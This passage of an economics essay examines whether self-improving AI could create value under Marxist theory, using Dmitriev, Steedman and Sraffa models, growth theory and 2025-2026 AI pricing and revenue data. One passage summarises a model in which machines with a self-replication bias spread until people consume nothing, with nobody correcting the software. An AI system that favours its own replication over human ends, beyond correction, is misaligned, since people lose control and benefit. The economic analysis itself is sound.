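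A reader named Rudy pointed out to Wright that people could upgrade the robot taxis to notice new demand. Wright answered, in *Ian Wright Responds on Machines and Value* (2021), that he could just as well have started with taxis that noticed it by themselves. Even then, he wrote, only human labour could create new surplus value, by "reprogramming or upgrading" the taxis or by replacing them with something better. He allows the robots any degree of adaptability at the start but assumes that people do all the upgrading afterwards. He gives no reason why the machines couldn't do it themselves, as they would in recursive self-improvement.

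Wright concedes more in his original essay in *Cosmonaut*. He ends it by imagining advanced machines that compete with people in every kind of work for a while. He calls them "hybrid capital" because they could produce surplus value until they became obsolete. In the long run he expects the distinction between human and machine labour to disappear, and he thinks machines that were our equals would probably not take our orders.

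The time limit makes sense for a machine that someone else has to replace. In a self-improving line of machines, each model would become obsolete, but its successor would take over the work, much as a firm outlasts employees who retire. If the line could keep adapting without outside help, Wright would have no reason to call its contribution temporary.

AI systems in late 2026 are well short of this, since people still choose nearly all the research questions. Wright's longer taxi test could be used to measure how far short they are. Two firms could sell the same service, one with staff and one without, to see how long the staffed firm took to pull ahead. If that time grew with each generation of AI, the difference between universal and particular powers would be shrinking. The difference was never absolute, because no single person can do every job either, and a taxi driver would need years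 of training to design a chip.

### The terms on which people work

Ross thinks Wright was mistaken to look for a special ability. On his reading of Marx, profit comes from wage labour, which is a relation between people. Workers own no means of production, so they have to sell their working time, and employers sell what the workers make for more than they pay in wages. His example is Albert Einstein, who worked out special relativity in his spare time while employed at a patent office. The theory later transformed industry, but on Ross's account only the patent work contributed to profits.

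A machine is different because firms make it and sell it to one another. Suppose a robot costs £10,000, including its upkeep, and makes 10,000 widgets, which sell for £1.50 each. Its owner makes a profit of £5,000, so other firms buy the same robot and produce more widgets, until the price falls to £1 and the profit disappears, however clever the robot is. Firms don't manufacture workers. Ross argues that competition pushes wages towards subsistence, and that owners keep the rest because as a class they control the means of production.

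But it isn't obvious why competition should eliminate only the profit on machines. If employers paid workers £1 for widgets that sold for £1.50, new firms would have just as much reason to enter the market, and the price would fall or wages would rise. Ross has to reply that too few new firms can enter because ownership is restricted, but restricted ownership could also protect the profit on robots.

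Ross does consider an owner with a monopoly on a robot. The owner can charge what the goods would cost to make without the robot and keep the difference, which Ross describes as profit taken from competitors. This is plausible as long as those competitors exist, but it doesn't explain what would happen if every firm used robots and a few companies owned them all.

### Slaves, oxen and machines that own themselves

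Ross holds that slaves produce no surplus value, whatever their abilities. Wright had argued against this position on the mailing list in 2005, in reply to a member called Nicky. He reasoned that slave-owners made profits and that profit is a form of surplus value, so the wage relation can't be its only source.

Suppose two cotton farms sell at the same price, but one pays wages and the other spends the same amount on feeding and housing enslaved workers. Apart from what the second owner paid for the workers, both farms make the same profit. This is the taxi test with human workers in both cases. If only the first farm's profit counts as surplus value, the term reflects a difference in the workers' legal position, which matters enormously to them but doesn't change the farm's income.

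Ross compares a self-reproducing robot to a slave. In his example, the robot works ten hours a day, covers its own maintenance and reproduction in four, and makes widgets in the other six. He argues that under perfect competition the widgets' price would fall to zero, so the owner would have useful goods but no profit. If so, the price would fall because anyone could make widgets for nothing, whether or not the robot resembles a slave. Cotton grown by slaves kept its price because land, food and the slaves themselves were expensive.

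Draught animals are also property, but they could not run the farm. Adam Smith wrote of a farmer's "labouring servants" and "labouring cattle" as if they did the same kind of work. Renaud and Cockshott quote a passage in which he groups the price of an ox with the price of farm tools, and its feed with the servants' keep. A slave-owner would account for a slave in the same way, with a price paid once and food paid for daily.

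Distinguishing the slave from the ox therefore requires mentioning what the slave can do, whereas distinguishing the slave from the wage worker requires mentioning how each comes to be working. Wright's thesis makes only the first distinction, and Ross's makes only the second.

In the same discussion with Nicky, Wright raised the case of machines that own themselves. He argued that if such machines earned wages, non-human labour would have to count as a possible cause of surplus value in Marx's theory. His correspondent Levy thought this would never happen, because an owner has no reason to pay a robot and designers would build in safeguards against independence. Levy considered slavery a better analogy. Wright agreed, because slavery is real, but maintained that the kind of work matters, not the kind of thing that does it.

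Suppose an AI system does work worth £70 a day and needs £40 of electricity and repairs, so its owner keeps £30. A court then frees the system, and it works for its former owner for £40 a day, paying for its own upkeep. The former owner still keeps £30. By Ross's criterion, that £30 becomes surplus value after the ruling, although the system does the same work as before.

Ross could reply that only people can be wage workers, but the law already treats companies as persons for many purposes. Renaud and Cockshott note that Marx described capitalists as actors wearing a mask, and they argue that a computer could wear one too. On the social account, recursive self-improvement would never make an AI system a source of value as long as someone owned it, but a change in the law could do so for a fairly mediocre system.

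### Horses, steam engines and universal robots

Renaud and Cockshott, who are computer scientists, begin with physical work. In the eighteenth century, James Watt hired out steam engines and needed to measure how much work they did. His customers would otherwise have used horses, so he measured how much work a horse could do. In doing so, he separated power, the ability to do work, from the work itself. They argue that Marx essentially took his distinction between labour-power and labour from Watt. On Watt's scale, an engine, a horse and a man hauling weights all do the same kind of work in different amounts, so physical effort gives no reason to single out people.

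Marx singled out human workers because they plan. He contrasted an architect, who pictures a building before putting it up, with a bee, which builds by instinct. Renaud and Cockshott think biology has made this distinction untenable. Wolves divide a hunt between chasers and ambushers, and spiders in experiments appear to plan a route to their prey. In their view, only humans combine hands, language and insight into other minds. A horse can pull but can't spin thread or tend a ship's sails, whereas an employer can set a person to almost any task. They call human beings "universal robots", after the artificial workers in Karel Čapek's play *Rossum's Universal Robots*.

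Computers already have a similar flexibility with information, as Turing's work implied. Physical work has proved harder to automate. In 2016, colleagues of Renaud and Cockshott at the University of Glasgow were developing a robot to fold clothes. It weighed a ton, and the university had to reinforce the floor beneath it. Renaud and Cockshott conclude that robots will not seriously threaten to replace people in the labour market until universal robots exist. They expect that owners could then make profits without workers.

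This defence of human labour is therefore temporary, like Wright's. It would still hold against an AI system that could do research but had nothing as versatile as hands.

Renaud and Cockshott also analyse manufacturing as a way of putting information into materials. Potters in Roman Gaul carved a mould once and used it to put the same decoration on many pots. The mould contributed only what the carver had put into it, which resembles Marx's view that a machine passes on value without creating any. But an AI system that designed the decoration would be doing the carver's job. Self-designing machines are therefore the clearest counterexample to the idea that human design makes the carver special.

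Their main reason for keeping labour as the measure of value is that it predicts prices better than oil, energy or steel does. They claim that in almost any country, the correlation between the labour an industry's output requires and what that output sells for is above 95 per cent. They take this to mean that labour determines 95 per cent of the variation. But a correlation of 0.95 accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation (0.95² ≈ 0.90), and it doesn't show that labour causes it.

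Differences in industry size also raise the figure. A country's car industry employs more people and sells more than its umbrella industry, whatever determines the price of a car. Size raises the figures for the other measures too, so labour's advantage over them may still be real.

All this evidence comes from economies where every industry employs people, and Renaud and Cockshott acknowledge that the theory has depended on this. In one explanation they cite, from the mathematicians Emmanuel Farjoun and Moshé Machover, a biscuit maker is unlikely to survive if its price doesn't cover all the wages paid along its supply chain, back to the farm. Wages therefore limit how low prices can go, and prices tend to cluster around labour content. If robots did all the work without wages, this limit would disappear, and the correlation might too.

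### Machines as variable capital

Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, a Marxist, argues that a sufficiently general AI could create value. He co-wrote *Inhuman Power* (2019), a book on Marxism and AI, with Dyer-Witheford and Steinhoff. The book distinguishes narrow AI, which works in a single domain, from artificial general intelligence, which could apply what it learned in one domain to another.

Marx calls spending on machines and materials constant capital because their value passes into the product without increasing. He calls spending on labour-power variable capital because workers can add more value than they cost. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, an online summary of the book, machinery that took over human perception and cognition would turn from constant into variable capital and could generate surplus value by itself. The summary contrasts this view with a strand of Italian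 Marxism that still treats cognition as exclusively human.

The book treats today's AI as dependent on people. The summary describes workers in countries such as Indonesia, India and Venezuela who clean data for low pay, and it classes existing AI as fixed capital that reduces the labour time needed for production. Kjøsen and his co-authors, like Wright, argue that whether only human labour can create value depends on what machines can do. Wright concedes at the end of a defence of human labour that machines could create value, whereas Kjøsen and his co-authors treat that possibility as a central question about AI.

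Ross would object that a clever machine is still a commodity. If variable capital means wages, a more capable machine still doesn't count, because the company buys it outright. If it means whatever can adapt and produce more than its upkeep requires, a general AI would count without being paid. Marx didn't need to choose between these definitions because human workers fitted both.

### Which answers AI could overturn

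Wright and Cockshott disagreed in 2005 about whether what counts as a source of value is a matter of fact. Wright insisted that it is, because money in a real economy measures and controls something regardless of what theorists decide. Cockshott thought value could be defined to include robots' work, but he asked whose hours would count when self-flying aircraft, automated trains and one-armed factory robots were all at work.

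For AI systems, one candidate measure of value is computation. Renaud and Cockshott compare an hour of standard labour with a cycle of a standard computer, although they don't propose the cycle as a measure of value. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, an answer that needed 300 units of computation this year would need 100 the next, and its "computing value" would fall by two thirds. Marx's labour values fall in the same way when productivity rises. Whether prices would also fall is an empirical question.

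The accounts differ in what they would need to explain about an economy run by machines.

| Why human labour is special | Could more capable AI overturn it? | What it implies about prices |
|---|---|---|
| People can adapt to any kind of work (Wright) | Yes, if AI can redesign its own work without help | Profits grow through innovation, but their starting level is unexplained |
| People are the only universal workers (Renaud and Cockshott) | Yes, with versatile robots as well as research ability | Prices track labour while every industry needs people |
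| Workers sell their labour-power for wages (Ross) | No, but a change in legal status could | None without his further argument about competition |
| Value means human labour time | No | None |

Ross's argument about competition leads to the prediction that goods made by machines will sell for what they cost to produce. This could be false. Better AI might affect whether it holds by making machines cheaper to copy, but it also depends on how easily rivals can enter a market. An economist could make the same prediction without using the concept of labour value.

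If a machine's abilities determine whether it can create value, the objection's first two premises conflict. Machines that designed, built and maintained their successors without people would probably have to notice problems, change their methods and take on new kinds of work. According to Wright and Kjøsen, those abilities would make the machines sources of value. The premises would be compatible only if a collection of narrow machines could together manage the whole process without any general ability to adapt, but repeated redesign would be hard without that ability.

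If value means human labour time, the first premise remains true however far AI advances, but it does not help predict whether a chip made entirely by machines would sell for nothing or for thousands of pounds.

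## Prices and profits in production without labour

Since the 1890s, economists have studied imaginary economies that have no workers, and they have found that prices and profits can both be above zero. The objection's third premise would matter a great deal to investors if a labour value of zero also meant a price and a profit of zero.

### Dmitriev's machines

The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev described the first of these economies in an 1898 essay on David Ricardo, later included in his *Economic Essays*. He first showed how to calculate all the labour in a product, including the labour in its tools and in the tools that made them, by solving a set of equations. He then supposed that machines produced everything, including more machines, with no living labour. He concluded that the owners could still make a profit, and that it would be essentially the same as the profit of a capitalist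 who hires workers. Dmitriev was not hostile to the labour theory of value, since the subtitle of his essays, as given in Vassar's *Vladimir K. Dmitriev, 1868-1913*, describes them as a synthesis of that theory with the theory of marginal utility.

A very small economy is enough to show how this works. In a year, ten machines wear out in making twelve new ones. Alternatively, one machine wears out in making 24 loaves. Nobody works. Owners move their machines to whichever use pays better, until both earn the same rate of profit, r. If a machine trades for p loaves, then

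10p(1 + r) = 12p

p(1 + r) = 24

In the first equation p cancels out, so r is 20 per cent. The second then gives p = 24 / 1.2 = 20, so a machine trades for 20 loaves.

Labour values can't explain that figure. No labour goes into the machine or the loaf, so both have a labour value of zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined.

Competition doesn't push the price of bread down to zero in this example, although Ross argued that it would do so for robot-made widgets. A machine can't make other machines while it is baking, so if 24 loaves bought fewer than 1.2 machines, owners would switch from baking to making machines until bread became scarcer and its price recovered.

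The owners can also take the profit as bread. If they have 120 machines, 100 of them can make 120 replacements while the other 20 bake 480 loaves. The 120 machines are worth 2,400 loaves, and 480 is 20 per cent of that. The owners can take this much bread every year without running down their stock of machines, but anyone who owns no machines and has nothing else to sell gets none.

The next table changes one method of production at a time.

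| Change | Rate of profit | Loaves per machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20 |
| One machine bakes 48 loaves | 20% | 40 |
| Ten machines make 10 | 0% | 24 |
| Ten machines make 11 | 10% | 21.8 |
| Ten machines make 15 | 50% | 16 |

Profit depends on how many machines ten machines can make. The last row is a simple model of recursive self-improvement, in which machines have become better at making machines. Their labour value is zero before and after the improvement, but the rate of profit rises from 20 to 50 per cent. In this economy, at least, the objection's conclusion doesn't follow from its third premise.

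### From von Neumann to Steedman

John von Neumann, who designed the self-reproducing automaton, also published a mathematical model of a growing economy in 1937. In the model, goods produce other goods, and workers appear only through the food and other necessities they consume. The owners reinvest everything left over. Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a maximum steady growth rate, and that at suitable prices the interest rate equals it. The model works just as well without the workers' consumption, so it also covers Dmitriev's case.

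In the bread economy both rates are 20 per cent. If the owners use every machine to make more machines, 100 machines become 120 after a year and 144 after two. If they eat half their profit, growth falls to 10 per cent a year. For example, 110 of 120 machines make 132 new ones, and the other 10 bake 240 loaves.

In *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960), the Italian economist Piero Sraffa showed that when an economy is merely reproducing itself, the methods of production determine prices once either the wage or the rate of profit is known. He also separated basic goods, which go directly or indirectly into making everything else, from goods that do not. Machines are basic in the example and bread is not, so doubling the output of bread left the rate of profit unchanged. In an economy run by AI, chips and electricity would be basic, while computer-generated films probably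 would not.

Sraffa's method does not require calculating labour values. The American economist Paul Samuelson had already called them a "complicating detour" in 1957, according to *The Marxist entanglement I*, a critical history of the theory. He argued that anyone who knows the methods of production can work out prices directly.

The British economist Ian Steedman extended this argument in *Marx after Sraffa* (1977). In his best-known example, two processes each produce the same two goods. Six units of labour yield a surplus value of minus one, yet every firm makes a profit of 20 per cent. The surplus value is negative because one process produces more of both goods per worker but ties up more capital. By shifting work towards that process, society could get more of one good with less labour in total, so that good's labour value is negative. Michio Morishima's remedy, as *The Marxist entanglement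 I* explains, was to count the minimum labour needed to produce a good instead of the average labour actually used. This restores the link between profit and surplus labour but changes Marx's definition of labour value.

Steedman applied the method to robots in 1985, in reply to Tessa Morris-Suzuki's article *Robots and Capitalism* (1984). She noted that the world had fewer than a thousand robots in 1970 and, by one estimate, more than 30,000 in 1982. She argued that once machines did the manufacturing, surplus value could come only from designing new software and first putting it to work. Firms would have to keep designing, or total profit would eventually fall. But she expected machines to take over writing software too, so design could sustain profit only for a time. Her argument is very close to the objection to recursive self-improvement made four decades later.

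Steedman (1985), in *Robots and Capitalism*, replied with an economy of three industries. All the inputs wear out in one round of production.

| Industry | Software used | Hardware used | Labour used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 1 | L | 5 software |
| Hardware | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 hardware |
| Consumption | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 consumption good |

The industries together use up all the software and hardware they make, so the net product is one consumption good. When L is 1 and the wage is half a consumption good, surplus value is 0.5 and the rate of profit is 13.31 per cent. When L is 0, surplus value is zero and the rate of profit is 31.73 per cent. The price of software falls from 0.226 to 0.115 consumption goods, while the price of hardware barely changes. Profit rises because the owners receive the whole net product, half of which previously went to the workers.

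Steedman concluded that full automation shows a limit of the labour theory rather than of capitalism. His example makes automation look too attractive, because it removes the workers without having to replace them with anything. If making five units of software without workers took one extra unit of hardware, his equations would give a profit of about 17 per cent. If it took two extra units, the profit would be about 7 per cent, less than with workers, and the owners would have no reason to automate. The example proves that profit without labour is possible, but the effect of each step in automation depends on what the machines cost.

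### Scarce inputs

A stock of 120 machines growing by 20 per cent a year would pass a billion in less than 90 years. Long before that, the owners would probably run short of something they could not multiply, such as energy, land or minerals.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which hardware and a fixed supply of electricity produce everything, including new hardware. To illustrate its general formula with invented numbers, suppose there is one unit of electricity, and output is four times the square root of the number of machines. Three machines then produce 6.93 units, four produce 8 and five produce 8.94. Every machine wears out, and replacing it takes one unit of output. The fourth machine is worth having because it adds 1.07 units, but a fifth would add only 0.94, so firms stop at four.

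The firms produce 8 units, of which 4 replace the machines and 4 pay for the electricity. Machines and electricity both have prices, but competition leaves the firms no profit, and all the income goes to the owners of the electricity. Investors who expected to get rich from self-reproducing machines could therefore be disappointed, as Roberts predicts. But the cause would be a shortage of electricity, which could also occur in an economy full of workers.

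Chips are a less permanent bottleneck, because factories can make more of them. While chips are scarce, their owners can charge far more than the chips cost to produce. Once factories catch up with demand, the price should fall to production cost plus an ordinary return.

Such an economy can have prices and still produce nothing for people to consume. In the version of the model that most concerns Ely and Szentes, software decides how much of each machine's output becomes new machines, and each machine passes its software on. Machines with a small error that favours making more machines multiply faster. Buyers can't easily tell them apart from well-designed ones, so market prices penalise the error too weakly to stop it spreading. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing. This result depends on the strong assumption that nobody intervenes to correct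 the software.

### The time production takes

Prices also depend on how long an owner has to wait. Suppose a machine can wear out in making 24 cheeses instead of 24 loaves, but the cheeses have to mature for a second year. The owner could have spent those two years earning 20 per cent a year by making machines. A machine worth 20 loaves has to bring in

20 × 1.2² = 28.8 loaves

so each cheese sells for 1.2 loaves. No labour goes into either product, and each takes the same amount of machine work, but the cheese costs 20 per cent more because it takes longer.

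For the same reason, an AI model that took two years to train would have to earn more than one that used the same resources but took one year. Shortening the time needed to produce each generation would reduce the cost of waiting, even if each generation used as many chips as before.

### Who owns the design

One baker discovers a recipe that lets a machine make 36 loaves a year. The machine still costs 20 loaves, and the baker needs 24 to earn the normal profit of 20 per cent, so the recipe brings in an extra 12 loaves a year for each machine. If the recipe leaks, all bakers can make 36 loaves per machine, and they compete for machines until one costs 36 / 1.2 = 30 loaves. The rate of profit is then 20 per cent again, and the recipe no longer earns anything extra. The price of a loaf has fallen from a twentieth of a machine to a thirtieth.

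The weights of an AI model, like the recipe, are easy to copy. The price of the model's answers falls to the cost of running it, including an ordinary return on the chips, if several competing firms have the weights or something equally good, can legally use them, and can get enough chips. If any of those conditions fails, the price can stay higher. A firm with secret weights can charge for its model's advantage over the next best one. A firm that controls the only large supply of chips can charge more than the model costs to run, even if the weights are public.

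Free copying removes the income from owning a design, but an AI system's answers still have a price as long as chips and electricity do. The effect on profits depends on what the design is for. If everyone copies a better bread recipe, bread becomes cheaper and the rate of profit doesn't change. But a method that lets ten machines make 15 machines instead of 12 raises the rate of profit from 20 to 50 per cent throughout the economy once everyone has copied it, and the rate stays there until some input runs short. A method of building better AI systems could have either effect, depending on whether those systems help to make more chips and power stations or mostly make consumer products such as greetings cards.

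### Whether these are really prices and profits

Marxist economists debated Dmitriev's economy on a mailing list in November 2007. Anders Ekeland argued that labour is the only real cost to society, so goods made without it would be free. He compared them to wild blueberries near Oslo that somebody could pick without effort. But the blueberries would be free only if there were more than enough for everyone and nobody could fence off the woods. In the bread economy, bread is scarce because the machines that bake it have other uses.

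Ian Hunt saw this, and replied that Ekeland had confused scarcity with the exploitation of labour. He wrote that if some things were scarce and privately owned, their owners would have incomes, but these would be rents, not capitalist incomes. Christopher Arthur (1998) had made a similar reply to Steedman nine years earlier, accepting the numbers but saying they represented "quasi rents", not profit.

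Economists generally use "quasi-rent" for what equipment earns while its supply is temporarily fixed, as with a chip during a shortage. The term fits Steedman's hardware poorly, because the hardware wears out every round and its owners replace it in whatever quantity they like. His 31.73 per cent would continue after supply had adjusted.

Cockshott (2007) accepted the case more fully than the others. He argued that firms are legal persons and could in principle be fully automated, with computers managing them and private property intact. If competition equalised their profits, which he called "a big if", Sraffa's equations would give their prices. Gerald Levy (2007) pointed out that Marx never analysed a fully automated economy, so no conclusion about one could show that Marx had contradicted himself.

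Hunt and Arthur concede what matters to an investor, that an owner can put in 100 machines and get back the equivalent of 120. Calling the difference "rent" will not make the owner stop. Their reply preserves Marx's definition of value, but no observation could count against it. Ekeland does make a testable prediction, that prices would fall to zero, but it holds only if scarcity disappears along with labour.

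In *Classical labour values*, Zachariah and Cockshott (2020) defend the theory by extending it to robots. Like Renaud and Cockshott, they single out human labour for its versatility. If equally versatile robots did all the work and people lived like the slave-owners of antiquity, the same equations could use the robots' time in place of human labour time, and the robots' construction and repair in place of the workers' food and housing.

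Valuing goods by robot time works for bread. Ten machine-years produce 12 machines, so each machine takes 10/12 of a machine-year, while a loaf takes 1/24. A machine therefore takes 20 times as much robot time as a loaf, and it sells for 20 loaves. But a cheese also takes 1/24 of a machine-year and sells for 1.2 loaves, so robot time doesn't explain the cost of waiting. Critics of Ricardo made the same point against human labour time, using matured wine as their example. The proposal could be tested in a future economy by comparing prices with robot hours. However, it gives up the first premise of the objection that self-designing machines would lose their value, because machines made by other machines would now have value.

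### Value from other industries

Caffentzis (2008) argues that automated firms profit from value made in other industries, an idea that doesn't depend on redefining anything. *From the Grundrisse to Capital and Beyond* illustrates it with a nuclear power station and a sweatshop. Investors move money towards higher returns until both earn about the same, although the sweatshop's workers create far more surplus value.

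Suppose each business has £1,000 of capital. The power station spends £900 on equipment and fuel and £100 on wages, and the sweatshop spends £100 on cloth and machines and £900 on wages. If every pound of wages yields 20p of surplus value, the power station's workers create £20 and the sweatshop's create £180. The total of £200 is 10 per cent of the combined capital. Once profits are equal, each business receives £100, so £80 of the power station's profit comes from the sweatshop.

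If the power station then replaced all its workers with equipment, total surplus value would fall to £180, but the automated firm would still receive £90, the same as its rival. If such firms held nine tenths of the economy's capital, however, the average rate of profit would be 1.8 per cent, and if they held all of it, the rate would be zero. The blog post *"End of work" literature* (2010) quotes an earlier essay in which Caffentzis describes this danger for capitalists as a class. He argues that every worker whom a machine permanently replaces reduces the total surplus value available to them. Morris-Suzuki's article reports that Ernest Mandel likewise thought automated firms could make profits only parasitically.

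On this account, a company with self-improving AI could prosper as long as enough people worked elsewhere, so the labour theory would give its investors no reason to stop investing. Transfers of value can't explain Steedman's result, however, because his economy has no workers left to transfer it from.

Caffentzis's theory predicts that profits will fall towards zero as an economy nears full automation, while Steedman's allows them to remain high. Today's data are much less useful for deciding between the two, because Marx allowed the surplus from each hour of work to rise, which could hide the fall in profits for a long time, and because many other things affect profits.

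Caffentzis proposes a "law" that industries become increasingly unequal in how much equipment they use per worker. Whenever science and technology make one industry more automatic, capital opens up others that need a lot of labour. He points to the growth of service work in the United States from the 1970s, which kept unemployment within its historical range as the share of jobs in factories and farms fell. An economist could check the law by measuring whether the gap in equipment per worker widens over several decades. A widening gap would not prove that value moves between industries, because economists who reject the labour theory of value also expect workers to move into services when factories need fewer of them.

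Comparing Caffentzis with Renaud and Cockshott suggests a better test. He expects prices to move further from labour values as industries diverge, whereas they report a correlation between the two above 95 per cent in almost every country. If both are right about the present, the correlation should be falling. Measuring that would require data on actual hours of work. *The Marxist entanglement I* objects that researchers usually estimate labour values from wages and other prices, and so compare prices with themselves.

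### Wages and returns when machines can do everything

In recent work, growth theorists treat labour as one input among several and study how wages change when machines can replace it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work with enough compute. He calls work a bottleneck if growth can't continue without it, and supplementary otherwise. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottlenecks but may leave some supplementary work to people. Output ends up proportional to a weighted sum of compute and labour.

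A person's wage then approaches the cost of the compute that could do the same work. If a computer that can do an accountant's job rents for £5 an hour, no firm needs to pay the accountant more than £5. Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero as compute grows, even if wages don't. Suppose people and computers each contribute 100 units of output, and compute then grows until it contributes 9,900. People still earn their 100, but their share of income has fallen from half to one per cent. Nearly all the rest goes to the owners of compute, which is the reverse of what Roberts expects.

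Some jobs may survive because they aren't worth automating. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated", since compute would be more useful on bottlenecks such as reducing existential risks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one of his assumptions and reaches a better outcome for workers. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing and handling objects, which people find easy, often takes machines far more computation than mathematics does. If essential physical tasks need enough compute relative to the supply, people keep doing them for a long time and labour keeps a positive share of income.

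The self-replicating production that Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek describe resembles the bread economy. When machines can fully replace workers, output can grow in proportion to the stock of machines, so each additional machine adds as much output as the last. In an ordinary economy, additional machines add less as they accumulate, because there are too few people to work with them.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) simulates the path to full automation. Growth becomes about ten times as fast as in its business-as-usual case, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. Slowing automation can protect wages for a time, but the economy forgoes a growing share of output. Fixed inputs such as minerals make the outlook worse for workers and can lead to stagnation as well as a collapse in wages.

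In the same model, compute may earn very high returns at first because it is scarce. Investors then build more until compute earns the same return as other capital, which may take a long time. An ordinary profit remains, and no part of the calculation depends on how much human labour went into the chips.

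## What falling prices would do to the building of better machines

The objection's last premise is that nobody would pay to build a self-designing machine whose value is falling to zero. But a developer deciding whether to build a successor considers its total revenue and how much of that remains after the cost of running the model. Both can rise even if the price of AI work falls a very long way.

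### Price, revenue and the profit from being ahead

A developer sells 100 million jobs a year, such as checking a contract or fixing a bug, at $10 each. Each job uses $6 of chips and electricity, which leaves $400 million a year for research. The table shows three things that could happen when the price drops to $1.

| | Price per job | Running cost per job | Jobs sold | Revenue | Left for research |
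|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 | $6 | 100 million | $1 billion | $400 million |
| Running costs fall tenfold, sales grow thirtyfold | $1 | $0.60 | 3 billion | $3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Running costs fall tenfold, sales grow fivefold | $1 | $0.60 | 500 million | $500 million | $200 million |
| Rivals force the price down to running cost, sales grow thirtyfold | $1 | $1 | 3 billion | $3 billion | Nothing |

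When the price falls tenfold, revenue rises if sales grow more than tenfold and shrinks if they grow less. Sales are harder to increase that much once customers have all they want. A hospital that takes a thousand scans a month needs a thousand scans read, however little each reading costs. Sales can then keep growing only if cheap readings create new uses, such as rereading scans from the past ten years.

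The developer is worse off in the last row than in the row above it, even though revenue triples. Its rivals have caught up, and because the money for research comes from being ahead, it has nothing left to spend on a successor.

Marx described this extra profit in *Capital*. The first owner to use a better machine can produce goods at a lower cost, sell them at close to the old price, and keep the difference until rivals adopt the same machine. He thought this was why owners kept introducing machinery, even though it eventually lowered the price of all their goods.

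### How fast prices are falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), of Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, they report that this cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question.

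The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66 per cent a quarter, and slows to a fall of 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition drives the price down.

Other methods give much smaller falls. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model to estimate the price, at constant quality, of a token, the fragment of text by which companies charge. This price fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 59 per cent, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. Almost all of the fall came from new models that went on sale at about the same price as weaker ones, while the list prices of existing models hardly changed.

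The two results differ partly because Epoch follows only the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu averages over all models on sale. Customers who need only last year's level of ability, and are willing to switch supplier, see prices fall roughly as fast as Epoch found, while those who always buy the newest model pay much the same per token each year but get a more capable model.

The trend in the price of a completed task is less clear, because a model that reasons at length uses many more tokens. Zhu could not establish a decline, but he had only one count of the tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and his series included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data. His result therefore doesn't contradict Epoch's.

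*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, while the price of running the best models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. An article from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rising cost per task to tasks getting longer. It estimates that frontier models still cost about 3 per cent as much as human labour on the longest tasks they can complete half the time, and that this share has not increased. Developers therefore keep lowering the price of old abilities while selling new ones for larger jobs that justify a higher price.

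Prices also fall partly because companies spend more on training a model so that it costs less to run. They can train a small model for longer, or on a larger model's answers, so that it performs like a bigger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Customers then pay less for each answer, but the developer has to recover a higher training cost.

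### What the companies earn

The leading developers' revenue has grown very fast, although some of the figures are much more reliable than others. It should be stagnating if falling prices were already removing the reason to build better machines.

| Company and period | Revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Full-year accounts in its share prospectus, normally audited |
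| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | The same |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | Part-year accounts, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | The same |
| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $81 billion a year | Recent sales scaled up to a year |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | Audited accounts, but leaked |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $50 billion a year | One unnamed source |

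The Anthropic figures up to June come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the later ones from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's 2025 accounts and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The last figure comes from a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. According to the same source, OpenAI expected the figure to reach $70 billion by the end of 2026.

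Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold in 2025. If its prices at constant quality fell as fast as Epoch's measure, it sold about 150 times as much work as the year before; if they fell as Zhu estimates, about 20 times as much. In both cases, the increase in volume far more than made up for the lower prices. This doesn't prove that lower prices caused the growth, because Claude could also do jobs in 2025 that no model could do in 2024. Slightly more direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which told investors that cutting the prices of its cheaper models had increased their use. As far as The Paypers reports, it didn't say whether the cuts had also increased revenue.

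Profits have followed more slowly. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, 2.6 times its revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion that year, but TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reports an operating loss of $1.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of about $33 billion. Anthropic's accounts show a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, mostly because notes that investors could convert into shares rose in value, which cost the company no cash.

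AI might not be cheap if investors weren't covering these losses, but their subsidy can explain only a small part of the fall in prices. Nils Lehr suggested in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that the price curve would be much flatter if it included the losses. But with the same sales, OpenAI could have covered all its 2025 costs by charging 2.6 times as much, whereas prices on Epoch's measure fall by a factor of 13 every year.

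### When rivals catch up

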